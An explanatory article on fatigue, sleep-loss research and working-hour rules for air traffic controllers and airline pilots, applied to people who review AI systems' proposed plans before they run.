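# Working-hour limits and fatigue rules for people who review safety-critical decisions

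## What is fatigue, and why do safety rules count hours?

Working-hour limits cap how long people in safety-critical jobs may work and set how much time off they must have between shifts. Airline pilots, air traffic controllers, truck drivers and doctors in training all work under such limits, because tired people miss things and judge their own tiredness badly. Some people now do a comparable job called plan review, in which they approve, change or reject a course of action proposed by an AI system before it begins. Whether they need hour limits too depends on what fatigue is and how it leads someone to miss an error.

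### The controller at Lexington

Early on August 27, 2006, an air traffic controller was working alone in the tower at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky, handling the runways and the radar. He had worked from 6:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. the day before and returned at 11:30 p.m. for the night shift. A two-hour nap in between was his only sleep in 24 hours. These details come from *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, wrote while its inquiry was still open. His nine hours off met the federal minimum of eight, CBS News reported.

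At 6:02 the controller told the crew of Comair flight 5191 to taxi to runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long and lit. The crew stopped instead at the edge of runway 26, which was half as long, unlit and open only in daylight. They sat there for 50 seconds, according to *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, an accident review by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. At 6:05:15 the first officer reported ready, and three seconds later the controller cleared the aircraft for takeoff. Neither named a runway. The controller then handed another flight over to the regional control centre, did an administrative task, and did not see the takeoff. The aircraft began turning onto the wrong runway at about 6:05:41, and its engines powered up for takeoff at about 6:06:05, so anyone watching from the tower had about 24 seconds to notice the mistake before the takeoff roll began. The crash killed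 49 of the 50 people on board.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists the pilots' errors as the cause. They failed to use the signs and instruments that would have shown them where they were, and failed to cross-check the runway before takeoff. The report lists two contributing causes, the pilots' off-topic conversation while taxiing and the FAA's failure to require a separate clearance for every runway crossing. Board members considered adding the controller's errors as contributing causes but decided against it, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

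The investigators concluded that the controller was "most likely fatigued", but could not determine how much fatigue affected his decision not to watch the takeoff, partly because he did not consistently watch takeoffs anyway. The NTSB had other explanations for what he missed: he expected no trouble with a simple taxi route, was paying more attention to the radar, and chose to do paperwork that could have waited. It also could not tell whether the pilots were tired, although the cockpit recorder had picked up the first officer speaking in a yawning voice. It could not tell whether a second controller, whom FAA guidance called for on night shifts, would have changed the outcome.

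NTSB board member Deborah Hersman agreed about the pilots but wanted nine more factors listed, including the tired controller, according to Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007). Later, Pruchnicki, Wu and Belenky, in *An exploration of the utility of mathematical modeling predicting fatigue* (2011), used a mathematical model of sleepiness to estimate that the controller's performance was moderately degraded at the time. They concluded only that a less tired controller might have caught the error, and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. The NTSB was much more confident about four other runway incidents between 2001 and 2006, where it judged that fatigue was most likely a significant factor. In those incidents, controllers who had had nine hours off or less lost track of an aircraft or a closed runway.

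The Lexington controller was a reviewer, meaning someone who judges an action that another party proposes and can stop it. He cleared the crew to take off at their request and could have cancelled the clearance for most of the next minute. Pilots mainly carry out actions, although each is also supposed to check the other. This difference matters when reading the evidence on working hours, because much of it comes from people who mainly act and only sometimes review. For a reviewer, the most important measure is the miss rate, the share of real errors or dangers that he or she lets through. A person who approves an AI system's plan before it runs is a reviewer in this sense, but someone who reads the log the next morning is not, because it is too late to stop the action.

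### Where fatigue comes from

Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform. It has several sources that behave differently, and the FAA's *Basics of Aviation Fatigue* (2010) describes five that are relevant here.

Time awake is the simplest factor in fatigue. The drive to sleep is lowest on waking and grows all day, but for about the first 16 hours the body clock roughly offsets it by raising alertness. After that, most adults slow down. A ten-minute break doesn't reset the count of hours awake the way a night's sleep does.

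Sleep debt is the shortfall in sleep that builds up over several nights. The average adult needs about eight hours a night, so someone who sleeps six hours a night from Monday to Thursday is eight hours short by Friday morning. One good night's sleep will not make up that shortfall. The FAA gives the hypothetical example of someone who misses a night's sleep, naps for three hours the next morning and then sleeps nine hours on each of the following two nights. That person still needs another day to recover fully.

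The circadian low is the period from roughly 2 to 6 a.m. when the body clock makes people sleepiest. According to the FAA, it is worst between 3 and 5 a.m., and there is a weaker dip in the afternoon. Good sleep beforehand makes the low easier to get through, but it still recurs every night, so the only way to keep a task out of it is to schedule the task for another time.

People can also be groggy on waking, which specialists call sleep inertia. It lasts from minutes to a few hours and tends to be worse after a nap of an hour or two or when the sleeper has a large sleep debt. Only time clears it, not a break or a night's sleep. At about 5:15 a.m. on December 9, 2022, a colleague arriving for the morning shift in Brisbane found an approach controller asleep. There was no traffic. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) noted in *Fatigue management improvements underway after Brisbane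 Centre controller found asleep* that if a radio call had woken the controller, the result could have been late or wrong instructions. The ATSB's final report, *Air traffic controller incapacitation, Brisbane, Queensland, on 9 December 2022* (2024), attributes the episode to sleep debt from consecutive night shifts, the time of day, and very low workload. The controller had also done things that made sleep more likely.

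Time on task is how long a person has worked at one task without a break. The FAA cites studies in which errors and accidents became more likely after eight hours of uninterrupted work, and short breaks greatly reduced this effect. Time on task is the only one of the five sources of fatigue that a short break relieves. In jobs that consist of watching for something rare, people miss more of what they are watching for as time on task grows, which is called the vigilance decrement.

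The number of items a person has reviewed is a separate factor, though people often confuse it with the others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, lists workload among the causes in its definition of fatigue, which *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* quotes in full. But the FAA had little evidence about its effects in 2010. Crews who flew many short legs reported more fatigue than crews who flew one leg lasting just as long, but nobody knew whether the extra fatigue made them perform worse. Two reviewers who have each worked for three hours have the same time on task even if one has checked 30 items and the other 300. If the second reviewer starts missing things, the cause could be poor sleep, three hours without a pause, or the number of items. A break would help with the long stretch of work, but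 it would do little about the number of items and nothing about the poor sleep.

### Four kinds of rule

A cap on the duty period limits the time between reporting for work and being released, including time spent on tasks other than the critical one. This keeps both time awake and time on task from getting too long. Some caps cover only the critical work. For example, the federal regulation in force in 2006 allowed tower controllers up to ten consecutive hours of operational duty.

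A minimum rest period guarantees time free of all duty between two duty periods. For the same controllers it was eight hours. The part that matters is the sleep opportunity, which is the time left after travel, meals and washing. People do not always sleep for all of it. In March 2006, a controller at Chicago O'Hare had nine hours off between shifts. He got home at about 10 p.m., fell asleep in front of the television some time after 1 a.m., slept for about four hours and started work again at 6:30. The NTSB found that later that morning he cleared an aircraft to take off on a runway less than 15 seconds after telling another aircraft to cross it.

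Aviation's oldest hour limits are caps over weeks or months. *Fatigue in Aviation* traces flight-time limits to 1933, when the Aero Medical Association in the United States resolved to lower the monthly maximum from 110 flying hours to 85. A monthly cap gives only loose protection against sleep debt, because a pilot could fly a large part of the 85 hours in one week and still comply.

Finally, breaks within a shift limit time on task. Brazil's 2012 driver law allowed truck drivers four hours at the wheel before a 30-minute break, and its 2015 law raised that to five and a half. *Safety and health of professional drivers who drive on Brazilian highways* reports simulated accident risks for such schedules. With the four-hour limit, relative risk rose from 1.05 for eight-hour working days to 2.20 for twelve-hour days. Raising the limit to five and a half hours added at most 0.07 at any shift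 length. The figures come from a model rather than crash counts, but they suggest that breaks do not make up for a long shift.

None of the four addresses the circadian low unless the rule specifies clock times. The FAA had a rule that did, which required controllers to have at least 12 hours off after a midnight shift. The Lexington controller's short rest came before his midnight shift, so that rule didn't cover it.

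A schedule can satisfy all four kinds of rule and still wear a person out. The NTSB pointed out in 2007 that the regulations allowed a controller to work four ten-hour shifts in under 72 hours, with eight hours off between them. One way to lay that out is this:

| On duty | Time off afterwards |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 p.m. to Tuesday 2 a.m. | 8 hours, overnight and early morning |
| Tuesday 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. | 8 hours, evening and night |
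| Wednesday 4 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 8 hours, afternoon and evening |
| Wednesday 10 p.m. to Thursday 8 a.m. | Until Monday 4 p.m. |

No shift exceeds ten hours and no rest period is shorter than eight. The week totals 40 hours, with more than four days off at the end, and the employer could add a half-hour break every two hours without changing the shift times. But if travel, meals and washing take two hours out of each rest period, six hours remain for sleep, at a different time of day each time. The last of these sleep periods falls on Wednesday afternoon and evening, when it is hard to sleep. At 5 a.m. on Thursday, this person is seven hours into a night shift and in the middle of the circadian low. The example is just within the legal limits but far from normal practice, because the controllers' contract at the time set an eight-hour day. The Lexington controller's two shifts looked milder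 on paper, but he was still at work for more than 14 of the 24 hours before the crash.

### Why regulators count hours anyway

No blood test can measure how tired someone is. The FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Aviation Safety* (2010) states that fatigue has no easily obtainable biological marker, and treats the work schedule as indirect evidence of it. Asking people how tired they are is unreliable because they tend to report less fatigue than their performance shows.

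At Lexington, investigators knew when the controller's shifts began and ended, but they relied on his own account of his sleep. They could establish that both pilots had had more time off than the rules required, but Pruchnicki, Wu and Belenky could not estimate the pilots' sleep during that time confidently enough to run their model on either of them. Limits on working hours avoid this problem. A scheduler can plan around them, an inspector can check a roster against them, and a regulator can punish a breach without proving that anyone was tired, even if the worker admits nothing and the employer says he looked alert.

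Hours worked are only an indirect measure of fatigue. The FAA wrote that conventional limits reduce the conditions that cause fatigue without eliminating them. The limits are based mainly on the idea that fatigue rises linearly with time at work, and they don't account for how sleep loss and the body clock interact. Under a simple cap on duty hours, the ninth hour of a shift counts the same at 5 p.m. as at 5 a.m. Time off doesn't guarantee sleep either, since illness, a noisy home or a late night can interfere with it, as the NTSB's *Addressing Human Fatigue* points out.

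Another risk is that an employer who meets the limits stops checking whether staff are tired. *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine* warns that when hours become a "proxy for fatigue management", more sleepiness may go undetected. It quotes the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, as saying that obeying the working-time regulations is not enough on its own to manage the risk. The main alternative to relying on limits alone is fatigue risk management, in which an organisation measures or predicts tiredness and adjusts work accordingly, either alongside fixed limits or instead of them. The employer of the controller who fell asleep in Brisbane had such a system.

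## How much does sleep loss weaken attention and the noticing of errors?

Researchers usually measure the effect of sleep loss on attention with the psychomotor vigilance test. A person watches a screen, often for ten minutes, and presses a key each time a signal appears. The signals come at irregular intervals of a few seconds, and a response that takes more than half a second counts as an attention lapse. The test needs no knowledge or judgement, so a slow response mainly shows that the person was not paying attention at that moment. Reviewing takes more than attention, because someone can read a flawed plan attentively and still not see the flaw, but reviewers will miss even an obvious flaw if their attention lapses while they are reading that part of the plan.

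### Two weeks of short nights

David Dinges's group at the University of Pennsylvania studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for 14 days, with no other sleep allowed. The other 13 stayed awake for three nights in a row.

The four-hour and six-hour groups got worse on every test as the days went by, and the four-hour group declined more. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, an online summary of the experiment, the six-hour group ended with about as many lapses as people have after one night without sleep, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. The four-hour group ended about as impaired as people who had missed two nights.

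Compared with sleeping eight hours a night, the six-hour group lost about 28 hours of sleep over two weeks. Missing a single night did about as much harm, although it meant losing only eight hours, so the amount of lost sleep does not explain these results. The researchers found that lapses depended on how long people stayed awake beyond a threshold of about 15.84 hours, added up over the days. The table applies that threshold to the three groups and assumes for simplicity that people slept for all of their time in bed.

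| Time in bed | Hours awake per day | Hours over the threshold per day | Total after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 6 hours | 18 | 2.16 | 30.2 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 4.16 | 58.2 |

Someone who misses one night of sleep and stays up until the following bedtime has been awake for 40 hours, which is 24.2 hours over the threshold. After two missed nights, the excess is 48.2 hours. The six-hour group's total is therefore slightly above that for one missed night, and the four-hour group's is slightly above that for two, much as in the experiment. The threshold is an estimate with a standard error of 0.73 hours, so the eight-hour group's small total does not mean that eight hours is too little.

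Hour limits can allow nights this short. In 2006, the minimum rest period for American air traffic controllers was eight hours, and a controller who got only that much every night would probably have slept no more than the six-hour group.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the decline continues or levels off. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group. The five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed at first and then seemed to settle at a lower speed. Of these two, only the five-hour group had more lapses. The nine-hour group did not change.

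A week may be too short to see the full effect, though. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compares a group that had five hours a night with one that had six and a half. Lapses increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate of increase hardly changed in the six-and-a-half-hour group but was 2.7 times as high in the five-hour group.

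Recovery from sleep loss is slow, and estimates of how long it takes vary. Dinges, Pack and Williams found that people seemed to need two full nights of sleep to recover from a week of short ones. The 66 volunteers had three nights of eight hours at the end of their week, and the five-hour and seven-hour groups did not improve. The three-hour group improved quickly after the first night but then levelled off at about the same performance as the other two. The researchers suggested that the brain adapts to short sleep by working at reduced capacity, and that the adaptation takes several days to wear off. If so, a weekend is not always long enough to recover from a week of short sleep.

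### Misjudging one's own tiredness

In the Pennsylvania experiment, people on short sleep were largely unaware that their performance was getting worse. Their ratings of their own sleepiness went up when the short nights began and then rose only slightly, while their lapses kept increasing. The ratings also did not reliably distinguish people getting four hours of sleep from those getting six.

Other laboratories have found similar results. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several experiments in which sleepiness ratings jumped after the first short night and then rose modestly. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, the rise took a few days longer. Young men rated their sleepiness at 3.2 on a standard nine-point scale before a week of short nights, 3.8 after the first, 4.66 after the fourth and 4.73 after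 the seventh. Their evening ratings, taken separately, did not rise significantly.

Self-ratings still contain some information. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*, people had too little sleep for three weeks. Their average alertness rating fell from 81 in the first week to 53 in the third, while their average reaction time rose from 369 to 1,511 milliseconds. They did notice when they were in a very bad state, giving their lowest ratings, 29 on average, when the time of day and the hours awake were both at their worst and their reactions were slowest.

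But the same data show that self-ratings can be misleading. In the first week these people rated themselves as more alert than the control group did (81 against 65), although they reacted slightly more slowly. The control group's own reaction time nearly doubled between the first week and the third, from 322 to 593 milliseconds, while its alertness rating fell only from 65 to 63. Reaction times varied widely within both groups, so the averages are rough.

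After ten short nights, a reviewer will probably feel no less fit to work than after four, but will have more lapses. This is a serious problem for any rule that lets tired people decide for themselves whether to carry on. The evidence better supports a one-sided rule. Someone who reports being exhausted is probably right and should be able to stop early, but feeling fine is not a good reason to work past the limit.

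### The comparison with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, reported from a single test of hand-eye coordination that moderate fatigue impaired people more than the legal limit of alcohol did. Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, made the same comparison using a wider range of tests. Their 39 volunteers, most of them employees of a road transport company, took the tests while drinking enough to reach a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.1%, and again during 28 hours without sleep.

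After 17 to 18.5 hours awake, performance was on average as bad as at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After roughly 18 to 19.5 hours, it was as bad as at 0.1%. For people who got up at about 6 a.m., performance fell to the 0.05% level around midnight or a little before, well ahead of the circadian low.

Each average includes only the volunteers who, between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m., scored worse than they had after drinking alcohol, though people often quote these figures as if they applied to everyone. More than three quarters of the volunteers became worse on reaction speed than they had been at 0.05% blood alcohol, but only about 40% did on the accuracy of simple reactions. On some tests, a typical person might therefore take more hours than the average to reach that point, or not reach it that night.

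People missed 187% more signals on the reaction test after about 23 hours awake than after about 13. On the Mackworth clock, a passive watching test, they missed over 40% more signals and gave three times as many false alarms. Being less willing to respond would have reduced false alarms, so the rise in both kinds of error suggests that tired people became worse at telling a signal from its absence. A reviewer with the same problem would approve more bad plans and reject more good ones. Scores on the grammatical reasoning and memory search tests fell by only about 5% to 10%.

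The comparison also applies on real roads, at least for steering. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reports that drivers weaved more after a sleepless night, by about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% would cause. Many drives ended early because the drivers were too tired to go on.

Sleep loss does not have every effect that alcohol has. In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing*, Citek, Elmont and colleagues (2015) gave 29 adults the roadside tests that police use on suspected drunk drivers, once after a full night's rest and again after at least 24 hours awake. Sleep loss did not produce the signs of drunkenness, so a supervisor who looks for those signs could easily overlook someone who has been up all night.

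### Attention suffers more than reasoning

Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined 70 articles covering 1,533 people who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. To compare different tests, they calculated an effect size for each result by dividing the change in the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. They then reduced these effect sizes, with the largest reductions for the smallest studies, because small studies tend to exaggerate effects. A negative effect size means that people did worse without sleep.

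| Ability | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (lapses) | −0.76 | −0.95 to −0.58 |
| Working memory (accuracy) | −0.56 | −0.74 to −0.37 |
| Complex attention (accuracy) | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |
| Short-term memory (recall) | −0.38 | −0.65 to −0.12 |
| Processing speed (accuracy) | −0.25 | −0.50 to 0.01 |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | −0.13 | −0.27 to 0.02 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of −0.76 puts the average sleepless person at about the 22nd percentile of rested people, and an effect of −0.13 at about the 45th. The interval for reasoning includes zero, so sleep loss may have had no effect on it, but Lim and Dinges had few studies of reasoning and could have missed a real effect.

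Reasoning tests give people a clear question and a fixed rule for answering it. A reviewer must first notice which step, out of many, to question. I therefore can't confidently conclude from these results that noticing withstands tiredness as well as reasoning does.

 A tired reviewer might explain an error perfectly well once a colleague points to it, and still have read past it a minute earlier.

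Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision-making because the tests differed too much to combine. That is a large gap, since approving a plan is a decision, but some of the tests they included come closer to decision-making. In one such test, from a 1998 experiment by Harrison and Horne, 20 people had to finish sentences with a word that did not fit, which meant suppressing the obvious word and finding another. Those who had been awake for 34 hours were less accurate (effect size −0.59) and slower (−0.84). These effects are much larger than the average for reasoning, but they come from one small experiment.

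Other work finds that sleep loss makes it harder to hold back a habitual response. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* reports a moderate effect on two standard tests of this ability. In *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes*, García, Del Angel and colleagues (2021) compared 12 students who had gone 24 hours without sleep with 11 who had slept. After practising pressing the key that matched the number on the screen, the students had to press the key that did not match. The sleepless students got worse at this and at sustained attention. The researchers did not report a decline in switching between rules, but with only 12 sleepless students they could easily have missed one. If most plans are sound, approval becomes a reviewer's habitual response, and the reviewer has to hold back that response to stop a bad plan.

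People who have not slept may also fail to respond at all. Wu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological Mechanism of Attention of Sleep Deprivation*, gave 19 students six versions of a key-pressing test before and after a night without sleep. Failures to respond became significantly more common in four versions, rising from 0.3% to 1.5% in one of them. Wrong key presses did not increase significantly in any version. The study had no rested comparison group, so repetition or boredom could explain part of the change. In plan review, such a lapse delays a plan that waits for a response, but it can let an error through if the plan goes ahead unless someone objects.

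### Noticing one's own mistakes

People often realise they have pressed the wrong key almost as soon as they have done it. Researchers can detect a trace of this by using scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity around many wrong responses. They average the recordings so that unrelated activity largely cancels out. The average shows a negative wave, the error-related negativity, which peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the mistake, and then a positive wave, the error positivity, at about 200 to 400 milliseconds.

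The first wave shrinks when attention declines, even without sleep loss. In *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015) had one group of men do an hour of the vigilance test before a task with four possible responses, while another group did only the task. The wave was smaller in the group that did the extra hour, but that group did not make significantly more errors, and both groups slowed down by a similar amount after a mistake. This effect of time on task shows that a weaker brain signal does not always mean worse performance.

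*Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (Chmiel and Nadobnik, 2026) reviews 82 studies of brain responses in people who had missed sleep. Early responses to sights and sounds often stayed fairly normal, but later responses, which reflect how the brain evaluates what it has taken in, typically became smaller and slower. The clearest change was in the P300, a wave linked to attention and memory updating. The P300 follows something a person sees or hears, so this change is only indirect evidence about the brain signal that follows a person's own mistake. The overall pattern does fit the idea that tired people take in information but evaluate it less well.

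These experiments do not test whether people notice someone else's errors. The person usually knows which key is right and presses another by accident, so the brain can compare what happened with what should have happened. A reviewer who approves a flawed plan normally meant to approve it and did not know about the flaw, so nothing sets off an error signal. Studies of radiologists and security screeners, who search for problems they did not create, are closer to a reviewer's situation.

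### How far the laboratory results apply to real work

Some researchers think that much of the effect arises because laboratory tests are dull. They argue that a sleepy person struggles to keep up the effort a monotonous task requires, whereas an interesting task holds attention more easily. The meta-analysis is partly consistent with this, since performance suffered most on the simplest tests. The vigilance test is also unusually good at detecting sleep loss. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, found effect sizes of 1.59 to 1.94 after total sleep loss for its most sensitive measures, more than twice the average for lapses in the meta-analysis. These numbers can't be applied directly to a surgeon or a negotiator, but the vigilance test more closely resembles the work of a controller on a quiet night, or of a reviewer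 who approves nearly everything and watches for a rare error, than it does most jobs.

Motivation can make up for some of the loss. Chmiel and Nadobnik found that brain responses were often abnormal when performance had barely declined, which may mean that people were working harder to get the same result. It is less clear how long they can keep this up. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, people with a sleep debt from ordinary life did as well as the control group in the first ten minutes of testing on a Friday, but by the last ten minutes they had slowed down and were behind the controls. Another group with a sleep debt took naps and did not slow significantly. A short check at the start of a shift could therefore miss slowing that appears later.

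People who set their own pace can slow down to stay accurate. Lim and Dinges cite earlier work in which tired people slowed down on self-paced tasks and made few extra errors, although their own analysis found no general shift towards accuracy. A reviewer with time to spare might reread a plan until it made sense, but one with a long queue and a deadline cannot slow down as much. A tired reviewer's miss rate could therefore depend partly on how fast the work arrives.

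Van Dongen (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that sleep loss impairs some people much more than others, that these differences persist from one occasion to the next, and that prior sleep does not explain them. An hour limit that suits the average person is therefore too loose for some and stricter than necessary for others. In a team of reviewers who all work the same nights, a few people might account for most of the extra errors missed because of sleep loss, and the team's average miss rate would not show this. Asking for volunteers who cope well with little sleep would not solve the problem, because people are poor judges of how much sleep loss has impaired them.

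## How do the hour limits for airline pilots work?

Since January 2014, a regulation called Part 117 has limited how long pilots on US passenger airlines may fly and stay on duty. The limits are lower at night and on days with many flights. Pilots must also declare before each flight that they are fit to fly. Cargo airlines may choose whether to adopt the regulation.

### How the US rule came about

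The older American rules limited flying hours and required rest, but did not limit hours on duty. Pilots on domestic flights could then fly at most 30 hours in seven days and 1,000 in a calendar year (Goode, 2003, *Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?*). The FAA had tried to replace these rules in the 1990s, but the attempt failed largely because airlines objected to the cost, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

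In February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded the following year by ordering the FAA to write new rules on pilot fatigue. A law firm's summary, Littler's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Rest Rules*, calls the crash fatigue-related. The NTSB judged that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it could not determine how much this contributed to the crash and did not list fatigue as a cause. The crash is therefore weak evidence for any particular limit on pilots' hours.

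The FAA's final rule, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), gave airlines two years to prepare. It applies the same limits to domestic, international and charter flights, which the old rules had treated differently. The FAA reasoned that the same factors tire most people.

### Flight time and flight duty

Part 117 counts two kinds of hours. The first, flight time, runs from when the aircraft first moves under its own power in order to fly until it comes to rest after landing. A two-pilot crew may fly for up to eight or nine hours, depending on when they report for work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows 13 hours with three pilots and 17 with four, because they can take turns sleeping on board. On these longer flights, the pilot who will land the aircraft must have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty period. The pilot who will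 monitor the landing, and whose job is to catch the other's errors, is guaranteed only 90 minutes.

The flight duty period is longer than the time spent flying. It starts when a pilot reports for work and ends when the aircraft is parked after the last flight. It includes briefings, waiting between flights, standby at the airport and any trip as a passenger to reach the first flight. It excludes work done after the last flight, such as a simulator session. The FAA had also proposed limits on total duty, but dropped them after airlines and others commented on the draft.

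The cap on a flight duty period depends on when it starts and how many flights it includes. These are some of the limits for two-pilot crews in eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, the government's online edition, as they stood in June 2026:

| Scheduled start | 1 or 2 flights | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 to 4:59 a.m. | 10 | 10 | 9 |
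| 5 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 6 to 6:59 a.m. | 13 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 5 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 11 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

This is one of the few hour limits that also depend on the amount of work, measured here by the number of flights. Each additional flight means another takeoff and landing. After the same morning start, a pilot with seven flights must stop two and a half hours earlier than a pilot with two.

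The FAA (2013) answered questions from airlines and pilots' unions about how to apply the table. The clock starts at the scheduled reporting time, even if the pilot arrives late. To move the start back when a flight is delayed, an airline must notify the pilot before the previous rest period begins, or put the pilot on call under separate limits. It cannot do so just by calling the pilot that morning. The limit can change during the day if the number of flights changes. A crew that starts at 11 a.m. with three flights scheduled has a limit of 13 hours, which rises to 14 if the airline cancels one.

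### A 6 a.m. start and a 1 a.m. start

Suppose one crew reports at 6 a.m. and another at 1 a.m. Each crew has two pilots, is used to local time and has two flights to make.

| | 6 a.m. crew | 1 a.m. crew |
|---|---|---|
| Must be off duty by | 8 p.m. the evening before | 3 p.m. the afternoon before |
| Longest flight duty period | 13 hours, to 7 p.m. | 9 hours, to 10 a.m. |
| The same with seven flights | 10.5 hours, to 4:30 p.m. | 9 hours, to 10 a.m. |
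| Most flight time | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| Hours worked between 2 and 6 a.m. | 0 | 4 |

The 1 a.m. crew gets four hours less because it works through the whole circadian low. The 6 a.m. crew starts just as the low ends but has to get up during it, which is probably why its limit is an hour shorter than the limit for a 7 a.m. start. The number of flights doesn't change the 1 a.m. crew's limit, because nine hours is the lowest limit in the table.

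Both crews must have ten hours of rest before they report, including an uninterrupted eight-hour sleep opportunity. The old rule required nine hours of rest, which airlines could sometimes cut to eight. The FAA confirmed that the sleep opportunity may fall at any time of day. The 6 a.m. crew can use it at night, but the 1 a.m. crew has to sleep in the afternoon and evening, when sleep is difficult. A pilot who woke at 8 a.m. and could not sleep again would have been awake for 17 hours on reporting, roughly when many volunteers in the alcohol comparison reached the 0.05% level, and for 26 hours when the duty limit ran out. The shorter duty period reduces this risk somewhat, but a pilot who has not slept is already at risk in the first hour.

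The limit is reduced further for pilots who have crossed time zones and not yet adjusted. Pilots count as adjusted to a new region after 72 hours there or after 36 consecutive hours off duty. Until then, the airline must look up their limit using the time in the last region they were adjusted to, then subtract 30 minutes. For example, a New York pilot who reports in London at 11 a.m. after one night there is treated as starting at 6 a.m. If the pilot has one flight to make, the limit is 12.5 hours, compared with 14 for a pilot adjusted to London time.

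### Weekly limits and extensions

Daily limits alone would still let sleep debt build up. A pilot must therefore have had at least 30 consecutive hours off in the week before any flight duty. eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* (2012) also sets totals over longer periods:

| Period | Flight duty | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days (168 hours) | 60 hours | no limit |
| 28 days (672 hours) | 190 hours | 100 hours |
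| 365 days | no limit | 1,000 hours |

A pilot cannot average more than 47.5 hours a week over four weeks, so one who works a 60-hour week has to work less in the others. All of these periods are rolling, so an airline cannot fit two heavy weeks around the end of a month and count them separately. The FAA last amended these totals in 2013.

If something unforeseen happens before takeoff, the captain and the airline may together extend the flight duty period by up to two hours. They may extend it by more than 30 minutes only once before the pilot's next 30-hour break. The airline must report any extension of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within ten days and, if the cause was within its control, say how it will prevent a repeat. After takeoff, a crew may go over the limit for as long as it takes to land safely.

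Crews cannot extend their flight-time limit on the ground. If they learn while taxiing that the flight will exceed the limit, they must return to the gate. They may exceed it only if the problem arises in the air, where stopping at once would mean an emergency landing.

### Declaring oneself fit to fly

A pilot can comply with all of these limits after a sleepless night. Part 117 therefore makes the pilot and the airline jointly responsible for fitness. Pilots must arrive rested, sign a statement before each flight that they are fit for duty, and tell the airline immediately if they are too tired. The airline may not use a pilot who reports being too tired or has not signed the statement.

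In one FAA example, a pilot scheduled for six flights says after the fourth that he can fly the fifth but will be too tired for the sixth. The airline may let him fly the fifth because it doesn't have to second-guess his declaration. The FAA strongly encourages airlines to stop pilots who look tired, even if they say nothing, but it does not require this because it could not define a general, objective standard for the signs of fatigue.

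This arrangement is close to the rule that the evidence on self-assessment supports, under which people can stop work early because they feel tired but cannot extend it because they feel fine. Below the limit, however, it offers little protection against a pilot who is impaired and doesn't know it. The problem is worse with extensions, because a captain at the end of a long day must judge whether the crew can manage two more hours.

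Pilots may also know they are tired and not report it. A Ghent University survey of nearly 7,000 European pilots and cabin crew found that 35–45% avoided reporting fatigue or health problems because they feared for their careers, according to ETSC's *EU study highlights aviation safety concerns linked to regulatory and social gaps* (2025). The question covered illness as well as fatigue, so the figure for fatigue alone could be lower. Aircrew unions and an airline association supported the study. In an Australian survey by the ATSB, about a third of pilots had taken themselves off duty because of fatigue at least once in the previous year, and most of them felt this had left a bad impression with management.

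The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Article 89 Report* (June 2026) found no statistically robust causal link between working conditions and safety outcomes. But part of its data came from incident reports. If staff in insecure jobs are less likely to report incidents, a real link would be hard to find in such data.

### The European rules and the night-flight studies

European airlines follow flight time limits known as ORO.FTL. As in the US, the cap on flight duty depends on the starting time and the number of flights. A crew with two flights can be on duty for up to 13 hours if it starts at 6 a.m., the same as in the US, and up to 11 hours if it starts at 1 a.m., two more than in the US.

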